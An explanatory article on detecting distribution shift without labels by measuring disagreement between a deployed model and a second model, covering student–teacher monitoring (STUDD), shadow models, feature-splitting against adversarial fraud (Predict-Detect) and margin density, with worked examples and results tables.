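# Disagreement between models as a signal of distribution shift

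## What model disagreement is and why it can reveal a shift

Model disagreement is the extent to which two machine-learning models give different outputs for the same inputs. People who operate a model can use disagreement as a warning signal by running a second model alongside the one in service, called the primary model. They learn how often the two outputs differ in normal conditions and investigate when they begin to differ more. The comparison doesn't require correct answers, which in many applications come late or never.

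Card fraud is a typical case. A filter estimates the probability of fraud from a purchase's amount, merchant, place and time, then blocks the purchase or lets it through. The correct answer, called the label, arrives when a customer notices a charge and reports it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for fraud, and at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the loan has to run its course first. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval the blind period. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021) point out in *STUDD* that some labels never arrive, or arrive for only a fraction of the inputs because labelling costs money.

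A monitor that relies on labels can miss a drop in performance entirely if the labels arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated drift in the data for a mental-health classifier over 20 steps, with a monitor set to raise an alarm if precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) dropped by more than 5%. The alarm came several steps late when labels were delayed by a week (four steps), and never came when they were delayed by a month (18 steps). The second result follows almost directly from the setup, since only the labels for the earliest steps could have arrived before the run ended, but a bank whose fraud labels arrive a month late has the same problem.

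One can instead compare the new inputs with the old ones and ignore the model. But inputs change constantly and often harmlessly, as *Failing Loudly* (2018) noted early on. *Label-Free Detection* cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (a standard check on whether two samples come from the same distribution) was highly significant, but none of the results mattered to operations. Disagreement responds to a change in the inputs only to the extent that the change affects at least one model's output.

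### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. A shift that happens over time is usually called drift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between inputs and their correct labels, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, the fraud filter receives more purchases from abroad in December, but each kind of purchase is as likely to be fraudulent as before. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, as when thieves start placing small grocery orders, which used to be almost always honest. In a label shift, for example, the overall share of fraud rises, but fraudulent and honest purchases each look the same as before.

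The literature uses the term "concept drift" loosely. Cerqueira and colleagues follow a convention that counts any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels as concept drift, so a "concept drift detector" may well detect covariate shift.

None of these categories settles whether the model got worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, draw that line directly. Let R_S be the primary model's risk (its expected loss, for instance its error rate) on the original data and R_T its risk on the new data. The shift is harmful if

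R_T > R_S + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the user picks in advance. Everything else is benign, including shifts that make the model better. Their example of a benign covariate shift starts with points spread evenly over a unit square, where a point's label depends, apart from a little noise, on whether it lies more than 1/2 from one corner. The new points crowd toward that corner. The inputs have plainly shifted, yet a model that learned the boundary well still classifies them well.

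In fraud detection, distribution shift can come from people trying to evade the model. They use adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone alters on purpose so that a model misjudges them. For example, a thief who learns that a filter blocks large purchases might split one purchase into five. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes what happens when many such inputs arrive. Only the malicious class changes, and how it changes depends on the deployed model, because the attackers probe that model first. The attackers also have good reason to make the change hard to notice.

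### Measuring disagreement

Let f be the primary model, g the second model, and x₁, …, xₙ a batch of inputs. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which the two give different labels:

D(f, g) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If two fraud filters label 40 of 1,000 purchases differently, D is 0.04.

The ordinary value of D is rarely zero, and the models' accuracy confines it. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the limits: D can be no smaller than the difference between the two error rates and no larger than their sum. A filter that errs on 3% of purchases and a companion that errs on 5% must therefore disagree on somewhere between 2% and 8%. A monitor has to learn the ordinary level from reference data, meaning data from normal conditions, and look for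 departures from it. (How large a departure justifies an alarm is a matter for statistical tests.)

A divergence score is a graded measure on a single input. For a two-way decision such as fraud or no fraud, the simplest is the absolute difference of the two probabilities,

d(x) = |p_f(x) − p_g(x)|,

which one can then average over a batch. For more than two classes, the survey's general formula takes a norm of the difference between the two lists of probabilities and halves it. With absolute differences and two classes, this reduces to the expression above.

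Comparing models by their labels can give quite different results from comparing them by their probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a full disagreement between labels, though the divergence score is only 0.02. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 count as agreement, though the score is 0.44.

One can also compare models' internal representations. Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and the last layer turns the final vector into probabilities. These vectors are harder to compare than outputs because their axes are arbitrary. Rotating all the vectors of one network by 90 degrees changes nearly every coordinate but none of the information. A measure therefore has to align the two sets of vectors first or be unaffected by such rotations. Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two models' outputs differ, their representations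 must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But models with matching outputs can still have very different representations, so a large gap between representations is not by itself a cause for alarm.

### Why models that agree in training part elsewhere

Training selects a model whose outputs fit the labels in the training data. Where there are no training data, the labels don't constrain the outputs, which depend instead on the form of the model, its random starting values and other incidental choices.

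Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use an example from image recognition. In ordinary photographs, cars appear in cities and birds appear in nature. A model that responds to backgrounds and a model that responds to shapes will then give mostly the same labels, and no amount of testing on similar photographs will separate them. A photograph of a bird in a street will. Their formal definition takes a class of models and looks for the largest subset whose members all have low error on the training and validation data but give different labels, with probability close to 1, on data from elsewhere. The share of the class that this subset occupies is the degree of underspecification. (Taken literally the condition is too strong. They state it for two labels, and with two labels three models cannot all differ from one another on the same input. "Often" would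 do in place of "with probability close to 1".)

Even models much simpler than large networks can fit the same data equally well and disagree beyond it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a textbook model of epidemics in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, not β and D separately. For example, a disease with β = 0.5 per day and 5 infectious days grows at 0.3 per day, as does one with β = 0.35 and 20 infectious days, so both fit the first weeks equally well. But under the same equations, the five-day disease peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the twenty-day disease with about 58%. D'Amour and colleagues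 show a pair of forecasts whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

They also built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data that differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants they used. The predictors performed about equally well on British patients, but their performance varied far more on other patients, and their rankings in the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135). Predictors with different errors on the same patients must have different outputs, so this is also disagreement, though the experiment measured it only through accuracy.

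The same pattern is common enough for people who build monitors to rely on it. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work as finding that independently trained models often agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. This does not always happen, as a very small example can show.

### A line and a curve

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The primary model is the curve y = x², and the second model is the least-squares line fit to that curve on those inputs. The line's slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3), so its equation is y = x − 1/6.

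The gap between the models is x² − x + 1/6. Over the original range, it is largest at the two ends, where it equals 1/6, and it is −1/12 in the middle. The average absolute difference is about 0.064. At x = 2, outside that range, the curve gives 4 and the line gives 11/6, so the gap is 13/6, thirteen times the largest gap in the original range. If the new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the average difference is exactly 1, about sixteen times its old value. This increase can be detected without labels.

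But the line and the curve cross twice, near x = 0.21 and x = 0.79. Suppose the new inputs all gather within 0.02 of those two points. This is a drastic shift, from an even spread to two tight clumps, and yet the gap never exceeds about 0.012 and the average difference drops to roughly a tenth of what it was. A monitor that waits for disagreement to rise would raise no alarm. (One that also reacts to an unusual fall might.)

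The choice of measure can also reverse the result. If we label any output above 0.5 as positive, the line switches to positive at x = 0.667 and the curve at x = 0.707, so the two disagree on about 4% of the original inputs. Between 1 and 2 both are always positive, so the disagreement rate falls to zero even though the average difference between their outputs grew sixteenfold.

None of this depends on the true labels. If they follow x² all the way to 2, the primary model stays perfectly accurate while the disagreement rises sharply. If the line were the model in service, the same rise would come with a real loss of accuracy. When the true relation changes but the inputs don't, both models' outputs stay the same, and so does the disagreement. Solozobov, who lists disagreement between models among seven kinds of label-free indicator, found the same limitation in a monitor that combined indicators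 of other or similar kinds. On about 590,000 transactions with artificial drift, the monitor caught every covariate shift but missed concept shift that left the inputs unchanged.

### The strict and the wider sense

The line and the curve are an example of model disagreement in the strict sense, between a simple model and a complex one. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) give a real example in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, although they were asking whether a simplified network can be trusted as an explanation of the original. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict the closing brackets in strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. They then made simpler copies by reducing the vectors that govern the network's attention, its mechanism for picking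 out relevant earlier symbols, to a few dimensions.

A simplified copy of the model with only four dimensions left made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on strings whose bracket patterns had occurred in training. They disagreed considerably more often on new patterns. This disagreement revealed the shift, but the shift did little harm to the original, which remained almost perfectly accurate. On more deeply nested strings, the original's accuracy fell to about 75%. Another kind of simplified copy, in which attention goes entirely to a single earlier symbol, had matched the original elsewhere but disagreed with it on these strings. The copy was slightly more accurate there, so disagreement does not always mean the simpler model is wrong.

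In the wider sense, the two models may be equally complex and differ in the input features they use, their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their training goals. Much of the evidence about disagreement monitors comes from such pairs, so it may not apply to a simple model paired with a complex one.

There are several ways to build a pair of models. Cerqueira and colleagues train a student model to imitate the primary model's outputs. Sethi and Kantardzic divide the input features between two models. Other designs run two classifiers on each suspicious input, or compare likelihoods or internal representations. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) draw many variants of the primary model's last layer at random and keep the highest disagreement rate among them. A critic is a second model trained to agree with the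 primary model on old data and disagree with it on new data.

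## Training a simpler model to imitate the deployed one

A second model that imitates the primary one is easy to build, because training it requires no labels beyond those the operator already has. Cerqueira and colleagues based their monitor, STUDD, on this idea. They borrowed it from model compression, in which engineers train a small, fast model to reproduce a large model's outputs and then run only the small one. STUDD runs both models, with the primary as teacher and the second as student, and their disagreement rate is the imitation error.

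### How STUDD works

Suppose a bank wants to monitor its fraud filter this way. It trains the teacher on a batch of W purchases with known labels, then trains the student on the same purchases, using the teacher's outputs instead of the known labels. Both models then classify every new purchase, but only the teacher's answer decides whether it goes through. For each purchase, the bank records a 1 if the two labels differ and a 0 if they match.

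These zeros and ones go to a change detector, an algorithm that tests whether an average has changed. Cerqueira and colleagues used the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up how far the values exceed their running average and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. After an alarm, the bank obtains labels for the latest W purchases and trains a new teacher and student on them.

The student learns from inputs that the teacher was trained on. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) often classifies nearly all of its training inputs correctly, so its outputs on them are nearly identical to the true labels. A student trained on those outputs is closer to a second model trained on the true labels than to an imitation of the teacher. Cerqueira and colleagues considered whether reusing the inputs would cause overfitting and concluded from earlier work on model compression that it would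 not.

For each data stream, they chose the best-scoring teacher and then the best student for it from seven learning algorithms: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, single decision trees, support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and naive Bayes. On 14 of their 19 streams, the teacher and student used the same algorithm. On a stream of electricity prices, the student was more complex than the teacher, with gradient-boosted trees imitating naive Bayes. So although STUDD originated in model compression, its results are mostly evidence about pairs of similar complexity, not about a simple model paired with a complex one.

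### The experiment on 19 streams

The streams included insects flying through a laser beam, forest types, poker hands and credit applications. Cerqueira and colleagues compared STUDD with two fixed policies (never retrain, or retrain after every W inputs) and with several other detectors. W was 2,000 for most streams and 500 for six short ones. Three of the other detectors apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the teacher's outputs or to the input features. Others track the teacher's actual error rate, using all or some of the labels, which arrive either immediately or after a delay.

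They measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for a result no better than chance given how common each class is. A fraud filter that approves everything may be right 99% of the time, but its kappa is 0. The table averages the scores and label use over the 19 streams, except in the last three columns, which cover 16.

| Policy or detector | Mean kappa | Labels used for training, as share of stream | Streams with drift missed | Streams with a false alarm | Mean delay, as share of stream |
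|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.44 | 11% | – | – | – |
| Retrain after every W inputs | 0.53 | 98% | – | – | – |
| STUDD | 0.52 | 22% | 3 | 0 | 9% |
| Outputs against the preceding window | 0.49 | 31% | 1 | 2 | 12% |
| Outputs against the first batch | 0.51 | 39% | 1 | 2 | 11% |
| Features against the first batch | 0.53 | 83% | 0 | 4 | 7% |
| Error rate, all labels at once | 0.57 | 59% | – | – | – |
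| Error rate, all labels after W/2 inputs | 0.54 | 45% | 1 | 0 | 14% |

STUDD nearly matched scheduled retraining with less than a quarter of the labels. (The label column omits the labels that error-rate detectors use for monitoring, so it understates how many they need.) But a few streams account for much of STUDD's lead over never retraining. Kappa rose from 0.11 to 0.59 on one stream, where the task was to identify a sensor from its readings, and didn't change on seven others. Cerqueira and colleagues estimated a probability of about 75% that the difference between STUDD and never retraining is below 5%, which they treat as a practical draw. Compared with detectors that had some labels, STUDD did better only when those labels were scarce.

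The zero in the false-alarm column is less impressive than it looks. Nobody knows when a real stream drifted, so Cerqueira and colleagues took the first alarm of the detector with all the labels as the moment of drift. An alarm counted as false only if it came more than W inputs before that moment, and needless alarms afterwards didn't count. They also left out the three streams on which the fully labelled detector never raised an alarm, and those are the streams where any alarm would have been false by the same standard. (STUDD's label use there was the same as for never retraining, so it probably raised none.)

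The delays were long, since 9% of a 150,000-input stream is 13,500 inputs. But missing a drift did not always do harm. On one of the insect streams, STUDD raised no alarm and kappa stayed at 0.81, while the detector with access to all the labels triggered retraining and kappa ended at 0.74.

Cerqueira, Gomes and Bifet earlier tested the idea on drift with a known starting point in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection using a Student–Teacher Approach*. They shuffled half of the features of one class in the electricity and forest data streams, starting at a random point. Over 50 repetitions, the student–teacher monitor raised fewer false alarms than a detector that received labels immediately, but took longer to detect the change.

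### What later comparisons found

*Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (Werner, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested STUDD on the forest stream, using random forests of 100 trees. STUDD used labels for only 3% of the stream, and its accuracy was between that of never retraining and retraining every 5,000 inputs. A detector that compares input features used about half the labels and was slightly more accurate than scheduled retraining. STUDD also took by far the longest to run of the four policies tested.

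Accuracy after retraining is a doubtful measure of a drift detector. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, point out that detectors that raise more alarms tend to score better, up to a point, because the model then trains on fresher data. Fresh data help whenever inputs close together in the stream resemble each other, whether or not the detector has found a drift. On the forest stream, a rule that repeats the last label is right 91.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for a naive Bayes classifier. *The Window Dilemma* does not test STUDD, but the objection applies to STUDD's main experiment. STUDD's kappa could overstate how well it finds drift, but could also understate it, because a detector that seldom raises an alarm gets little benefit from fresher data.

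A newer benchmark, which shares its first author with STUDD, avoids the problem by scoring the alarms themselves. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled seven real data sets to remove any existing drift. They then changed the data from a random point onward, suddenly or gradually, by dropping the inputs with high values of one feature, reordering the features, removing some examples of one class, or relabelling one class as another. They repeated each setting 50 times with 14 detectors.

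STUDD ranked in the middle of the detectors tested for sudden changes to the features (average ranks of 6.4 and 6.8) and lower for sudden changes to the labels (9.6 and 9.9). Its recall, the share of drifts it detected, was 0.75 for reordered features and between 0.38 and 0.48 for the other sudden changes. For gradual changes, its precision, the share of alarms that fell within the permitted time, was between 0.06 and 0.10, so at least nine in ten alarms were false. SEED, which uses labels and was one of the strongest detectors in the benchmark, also had low precision for gradual changes, between 0.09 and 0.33.

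The stricter scoring only partly explains why this result is so far from zero false alarms. The benchmark also used STUDD with a different change detector, ADWIN, and the teacher was a decision tree that learned from the correct label immediately after each prediction. A teacher that keeps changing is hard to imitate, so the imitation error can rise even when the data haven't changed.

The same arrangement may explain why STUDD detected 41% of the sudden relabellings. Relabelling doesn't change the inputs, so comparing two frozen models would not reveal it. In the benchmark, however, the teacher had trained on the new labels, so its outputs could change. A detector that raises many alarms will also catch some drifts by chance. The benchmark supplied labels immediately, but STUDD is meant for settings where they aren't, so these figures may not carry over.

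### How close the student should be

A student can be too weak or too faithful to serve as a monitor. For example, the best constant imitation of the curve y = x² on inputs between 0 and 1 is 1/3, which misses the curve by 0.257 on average. If the inputs move to between 1 and 2, the average miss grows to 2, about eight times as large, compared with sixteen times for the straight line in the earlier example. But a student that is itself a quadratic recovers x² exactly, so its gap is zero on both the old and new inputs and can never trigger an alarm.

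A weak student also makes the ordinary disagreement rate noisier. Suppose a shift adds five percentage points to the rate, and the monitor measures the rate over windows of 1,000 inputs. If student and teacher ordinarily disagree on a share p of the inputs, the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/1000). This is 0.44 points for a student that ordinarily disagrees on 2% of inputs, so the rise is more than eleven standard deviations. If the student ordinarily disagrees on 30%, the standard deviation is 1.45 points and the same rise is only about three and a half of them. With the weaker student, the monitor would need a window roughly eleven times as long to show the shift as clearly.

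Cerqueira and colleagues recommend strong models for both the teacher and the student. They give the extreme example of a teacher that always predicts the most common label. The student copies it perfectly, so the imitation error stays at zero even if the data change. Something close to this happened on a stream of bicycle rentals. Around the 5,000th input, the teacher's predictions had become useless, with a kappa of 0, but the student reproduced them perfectly, with a kappa of 1 against the teacher's outputs, so the method raised no alarm.

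They attribute the failure to a teacher that fitted the data poorly. That is plausible, since no method got above 0.35 on this stream, but the quadratic example shows that a very good teacher and a student that copies it closely would also fail to signal the shift. Choosing the student that scores best on old data excludes weak students but not those that copy the teacher too closely.

Using the same algorithm for both models doesn't guarantee a faithful copy. On a stream of chemical-sensor readings, the teacher and student were both ridge classifiers, which draw linear boundaries, yet STUDD raised so many alarms that it used labels for 86% of the stream. The student is trained only on the teacher's labels, not its scores, so it can learn a somewhat different boundary.

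None of these studies, including those from 2026, varies the student's capacity while keeping the teacher fixed, so they don't show how large the gap in capacity should be. The five streams on which teacher and student used different algorithms don't show this either, because they differ in many other ways. STUDD did well on one (recognising movements from body sensors), missed the drift on another (identifying people by their typing) and failed on the bicycle rentals. The example code for the method of Cerqueira and colleagues in CapyMOA, the software library behind the 2026 benchmark, also uses the same algorithm for teacher and student.

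### Refitting a light model on recent data

An operator can also regularly refit a light model on recent labelled data, leave the primary model unchanged, and compare the two. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) calls the light model a shadow model. Its disagreement with the primary model estimates what Katz calls learning debt, the difference between the primary model and one that had kept learning from every new observation.

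Disagreement between the deployed model and a shadow model fitted to recent outcomes differs from the imitation error, as one of Katz's examples shows. A retailer's forecasting model has learned that a 20% price cut multiplies demand by 2.5. A competitor then starts running frequent promotions, and the same cut now multiplies demand by only 1.6. A student trained on the old model's outputs would also have learned 2.5, so the two models would still agree. A shadow model fitted to recent promotions would estimate about 1.6. It can reveal a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, but only because it is fitted to recent outcomes. A bank whose fraud labels arrive late would have to fit its shadow model to old purchases.

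An operator with recent labels could measure the primary model's error directly. The shadow model helps diagnose the cause. If both models do badly, Katz suspects the features, the labels or the data pipeline. If the shadow model does clearly better, the world has probably changed and retraining should help.

Katz would retrain when

P(shift) > (cost of retraining needlessly) / (cost of not retraining after a shift).

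For example, if a needless retraining costs $1,000 and an outdated model loses $500 a day for the ten days until the next scheduled update, the threshold is 1,000/5,000, or 20%.

Katz makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. One difficulty is that a light model fitted to a few weeks of data will differ from a large one even when the distribution hasn't changed, because it is simpler and was trained on less data. Comparing each light model with the one from the previous period removes the difference in complexity, but not the noise from small samples.

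Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, trained small decision trees to recognise six families of malicious software, with new trees for every two-month period. The trees had at most six levels and ten of the 2,568 available features. A decision tree translates directly into a list of if-then rules. The researchers compared the rules from consecutive periods in several ways, including the share of files on which both sets gave the same answer (one minus the disagreement rate) and each feature's weight in the rules. They also checked whether these measures were associated with changes in accuracy in the next period.

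The results depended heavily on the task. For trees that separated one malware family from another, the best measure was the correlation between the feature weights of successive rule sets. Its mean rank correlation with the change in accuracy was 0.42, but the value for individual families ranged from 0.09 to 0.81. For trees that separated malware from harmless files, even the sign varied between families. One measure of change in the rules had a correlation of 0.8 with the change in accuracy for one family and −0.85 for another. Two-week periods gave weaker results than two-month ones.

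In every test with fixed periods, some other measure did better than plain agreement between predictions. At least for these small trees, the features that the rules used were a better guide to accuracy than how often the predictions matched. All of these correlations are rough because Kalný and colleagues had few periods.

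## Splitting the input features between two models

A student that imitates the bank's fraud filter uses the same features as the filter. A thief who learns to get purchases past the filter will often get them past the student too, and then the two models won't disagree. Sethi and Kantardzic designed a monitor called Predict-Detect for this kind of opponent. It divides the features between two models and reveals the output of only one.

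They use the term adversarial drift for the change that such an opponent causes. The drift usually begins with probing. The thief submits variations of a purchase, notes which ones go through, and infers what the filter relies on. The thief then attacks with many purchases modelled on the successful probes.

Sethi and Kantardzic argue that using every informative feature backfires in the long run, even though it gives the thief more to imitate. Suppose two features both equal 1 for honest purchases and 0 for fraudulent ones. If the filter checks both, the thief learns by probing to set both to 1. Retraining then can't help, because neither feature distinguishes fraud from honest purchases any more. If the filter checks only the first feature, it is easier to evade, but it accepts (1, 0) as readily as (1, 1). The thief therefore can't learn by probing that the second feature matters, and many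 of the thief's purchases will still have a 0 there.

### How Predict-Detect works

The operator first ranks the features by how well each one separates the two classes in the training data. Sethi and Kantardzic use the F-value from analysis of variance, which compares the spread between classes with the spread within them. The operator then assigns the ranked features alternately to the two models so that each gets some of the best ones, since a random split could give most of them to one model. Both models still receive every input, but when training each model, the operator replaces the other model's features with a fixed default value so that the model learns to ignore them. Some systems divide naturally, such as an identity check that uses both a face and a fingerprint.

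Each model has to be accurate with its own features alone. If the second model can't recognise fraud, it will label an altered purchase honest, as the primary model does, and the two won't disagree. A weak second model also makes the ordinary disagreement rate noisier, as a weak student does.

Only the primary model decides whether a purchase goes through. The second model's output has no effect that a thief could observe, so even a thief who knows that the bank records all the features can't learn by probing which ones the second model uses. The drawback is that the bank lets through an altered purchase that the primary model approves, even when the second model correctly labels it fraudulent.

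To learn the ordinary disagreement rate, the operator trains both models on nine tenths of the training data, measures their disagreement on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth. The ten results give a mean D_ref and a standard deviation σ. Once the models are in service, the operator keeps a running average,

D_t = λD_{t−1} + (1 − λ)d_t, with λ = (N − 1)/N,

where d_t is 1 if the models differ on input t and 0 if they agree. A larger N makes the average smoother but slower. The monitor raises an alarm when D_t is more than θ standard deviations from D_ref in either direction. In the main experiments θ was 3.

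After an alarm, experts label the next N inputs, and the operator checks the primary model's accuracy on them. If the accuracy is more than θ standard deviations below its reference level, the operator retrains both models on the newly labelled inputs. Otherwise, the models stay unchanged and the labelling effort is wasted.

Retraining can keep the old division of features or make a new one. A new division takes account of which features are still informative after the attack, but it moves some of the hidden features into the primary model, where attackers can probe them. An attacker who recorded these features over several rounds of retraining might learn all the hidden features. Sethi and Kantardzic knew of no documented attack of this kind but still advised keeping the old division as long as it gives accurate models.

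### An example with ten features

Suppose the bank marks each of ten features of a purchase as suspicious or normal and numbers the features by rank. The primary model gets features 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the second model gets 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each labels a purchase fraudulent if at least three of its five features are suspicious. In a typical purchase with a stolen card, features 1 to 8 are suspicious. The thief can make some of them look normal:

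| Features altered | Suspicious features left, primary model | Suspicious features left, second model | Primary model's label | Second model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | Fraud | Fraud |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Fraud | Fraud |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 4 | Honest | Fraud |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | Honest | Honest |

Altering an even-numbered feature never changes the bank's answer, so a thief who learns only from probing will end up altering odd-numbered features, such as 1 and 3. Each purchase made this way adds a disagreement between the models. A thief who alters features 1 to 4 evades both models, so the monitor records no disagreement.

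The attack is easier to detect when fraud is more common. Suppose the models ordinarily disagree on 4% of purchases, σ is one percentage point, and 5% of purchases are fraudulent. If all the thieves start altering features 1 and 3, the disagreement rate rises to nearly 9%. With N = 1,000, the running average passes the 7% limit after roughly 900 purchases. But if only one purchase in 1,000 is fraudulent, the rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The bank would have to average over about 350,000 purchases for that increase to exceed three standard deviations of sampling noise.

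### Results against simulated attackers

Adversarial drift depends on the model under attack, so Sethi and Kantardzic couldn't use existing data streams and had to simulate attackers. They used four data sets: artificial data with ten features, mouse movements of humans and bots, features of phishing and legitimate web pages, and handwritten zeros and eights. Each stream had 20,000 inputs. Probing started after 1,000 and the attack after 10,000. To avoid regions where the primary model might be unsure, the attackers trained a group of models on the results of their probes and discarded any attack on which those models didn't clearly agree. In a longer version with 100,000 inputs, they made five attacks, adapting to each retrained model.

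The two models in Predict-Detect were equally complex but used different input features. The comparison included margin density, an earlier method that tracks how many inputs a classifier is unsure about (*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017). The table averages the results over the four data sets.

| Policy | Accuracy, one attack | Labels used, one attack | Accuracy, five attacks | Labels used, five attacks |
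|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 72.3% | 0% | 53.4% | 0% |
| Margin density | 72.1% | 0% | 61.3% | 1% |
| Predict-Detect, same division kept | 91.2% | 3.5% | 92.2% | 6% |
| Predict-Detect, new division each time | 93.6% | 2.5% | 93.9% | 5% |
| Track accuracy with every label | 95.7% | 100% | 95.8% | 100% |

Predict-Detect came within a few points of a monitor that had every label. It raised exactly one alarm per attack when it divided the features anew each time, but 24 alarms for the 20 attacks in the longer streams when it kept the old division. Hiding fewer features had little effect on accuracy, but with only 10% of the features in the second model, a single attack on the handwritten digits set off three alarms. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest hiding between 25% and 50%.

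The setup favoured the method in three ways. Half the inputs were malicious, so a successful attack could raise the disagreement rate by tens of percentage points. The legitimate inputs came from the same fixed pool throughout, whereas a bank's honest customers change their habits in December and could make the two models disagree without any attack. The attackers learned only from the primary model's answers, as Predict-Detect assumes they will.

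Sethi and Kantardzic also tested rarer attacks, though only down to 5% of inputs, and with a more sensitive setting of θ = 1.5. In these tests, the disagreements also helped them choose which inputs to label. On the artificial data, with 5% of inputs malicious and a limit of 25 labels out of 500 inputs, they used up to half of the labels on inputs where the models disagreed. About 48% of the labelled inputs were malicious, compared with 4% under random choice. The F-measure, which combines precision with the share of malicious inputs caught, was 0.84 instead of 0.66.

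### Margins as disagreement among features

A classifier's margin is the region near its decision boundary, where a small change to the input could reverse the label. A linear support vector machine labels an input x by the sign of w·x + b, where w holds a weight for each feature and b is a constant. Its margin is the set of inputs with |w·x + b| ≤ 1. Margin density is the share of recent inputs that fall in the margin, and the monitor raises an alarm when this share moves far from its usual level.

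This can be read as a comparison between feature subsets. Let s_A be the part of the score that comes from one half of the features and s_B the part from the other half, with b divided between them. If s_A is −2 and s_B is 1.5, the two halves strongly indicate opposite classes, and their sum of −0.5 lies inside the margin. A score inside the margin doesn't always mean that the halves conflict, since −0.2 and −0.3 also add up to −0.5.

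Decision trees have no margin of this kind, so Sethi and Kantardzic defined one using votes. They trained many trees, each on a random subset of the features, and counted an input as inside the margin if the winning label got at most 75% of the votes.

Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, had already used the same cut-off to judge single files. They measure agreement as A = 2|v − 0.5|, where v is the share of models that vote "malicious", and call a file uncertain if A is below 0.5. They tested this on PDFrate, which detects malicious PDF documents using 202 features and a forest of 1,000 trees. Among about 100,000 harmless documents from a real network, 0.5% were uncertain with one training set and 1.6% with another.

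They also found that the models have to use different features. They built a group of 100 support vector machines and tested it on two sets of 100 malicious files, altered to evade a single support vector machine. The group flagged none of the altered files when each machine was trained on a random part of the data with all the features. When each was trained on all the data but only 10% of the features, the group flagged 99 files in one set and 92 in the other, and still cleared 93 of 100 harmless files. But at 12.5% of the features it flagged only 5 and 1 of the altered files, and at 5% it cleared only 2 of the harmless ones.

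Margin density uses this kind of disagreement to monitor data streams. Sethi and Kantardzic took six ordinary data sets and, halfway through each, scrambled either the most or the least informative quarter of the features for one class. Margin density caught all six harmful changes with one false alarm, and raised no alarms over the six harmless ones. A detector that compared the distributions of the features also caught the harmful changes, but raised 12 alarms over the harmless ones. On four security data sets (two of spam, one of phishing pages and one of network intrusions), margin density used labels for about 11% of the stream on average, and its accuracy was within about a percentage point of that of a monitor that had every label.

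The 2017 experiments had already shown why margin density did so badly against the simulated attackers. On artificial data with two features, a shift in one feature raised the margin density of a support vector machine by 0.43. When both features shifted, the error rate rose by 50 points, but the margin density hardly changed because the inputs had moved past the margin to the other side of the boundary. Sethi and Kantardzic called such changes rare in practice, but an attacker who can probe all the features has good reason to produce one.

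### Redundant features and attacks on both halves

Predict-Detect needs redundancy, meaning that either half of the features must be enough to classify most inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic checked this on five security data sets by training a linear model on each subset and reporting the accuracy of the worst one:

| Data set | All features | Two subsets | Three subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
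| Phishing pages | 96.3% | 92.1% | 88.2% |
| Spam | 96.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| SpamAssassin emails | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Network intrusions | 98.1% | 97.1% | 92.1% |

For most of these data sets, halving the features lowers performance by a point or less. On the phishing pages the loss is about four points, and the operator bears it even when nobody attacks. A bank whose filter depends mainly on two or three features would have more trouble. Margin density also needs a model that spreads its weight over many features. It failed to detect the drift in the phishing data when used with a form of logistic regression that keeps as few features as possible.

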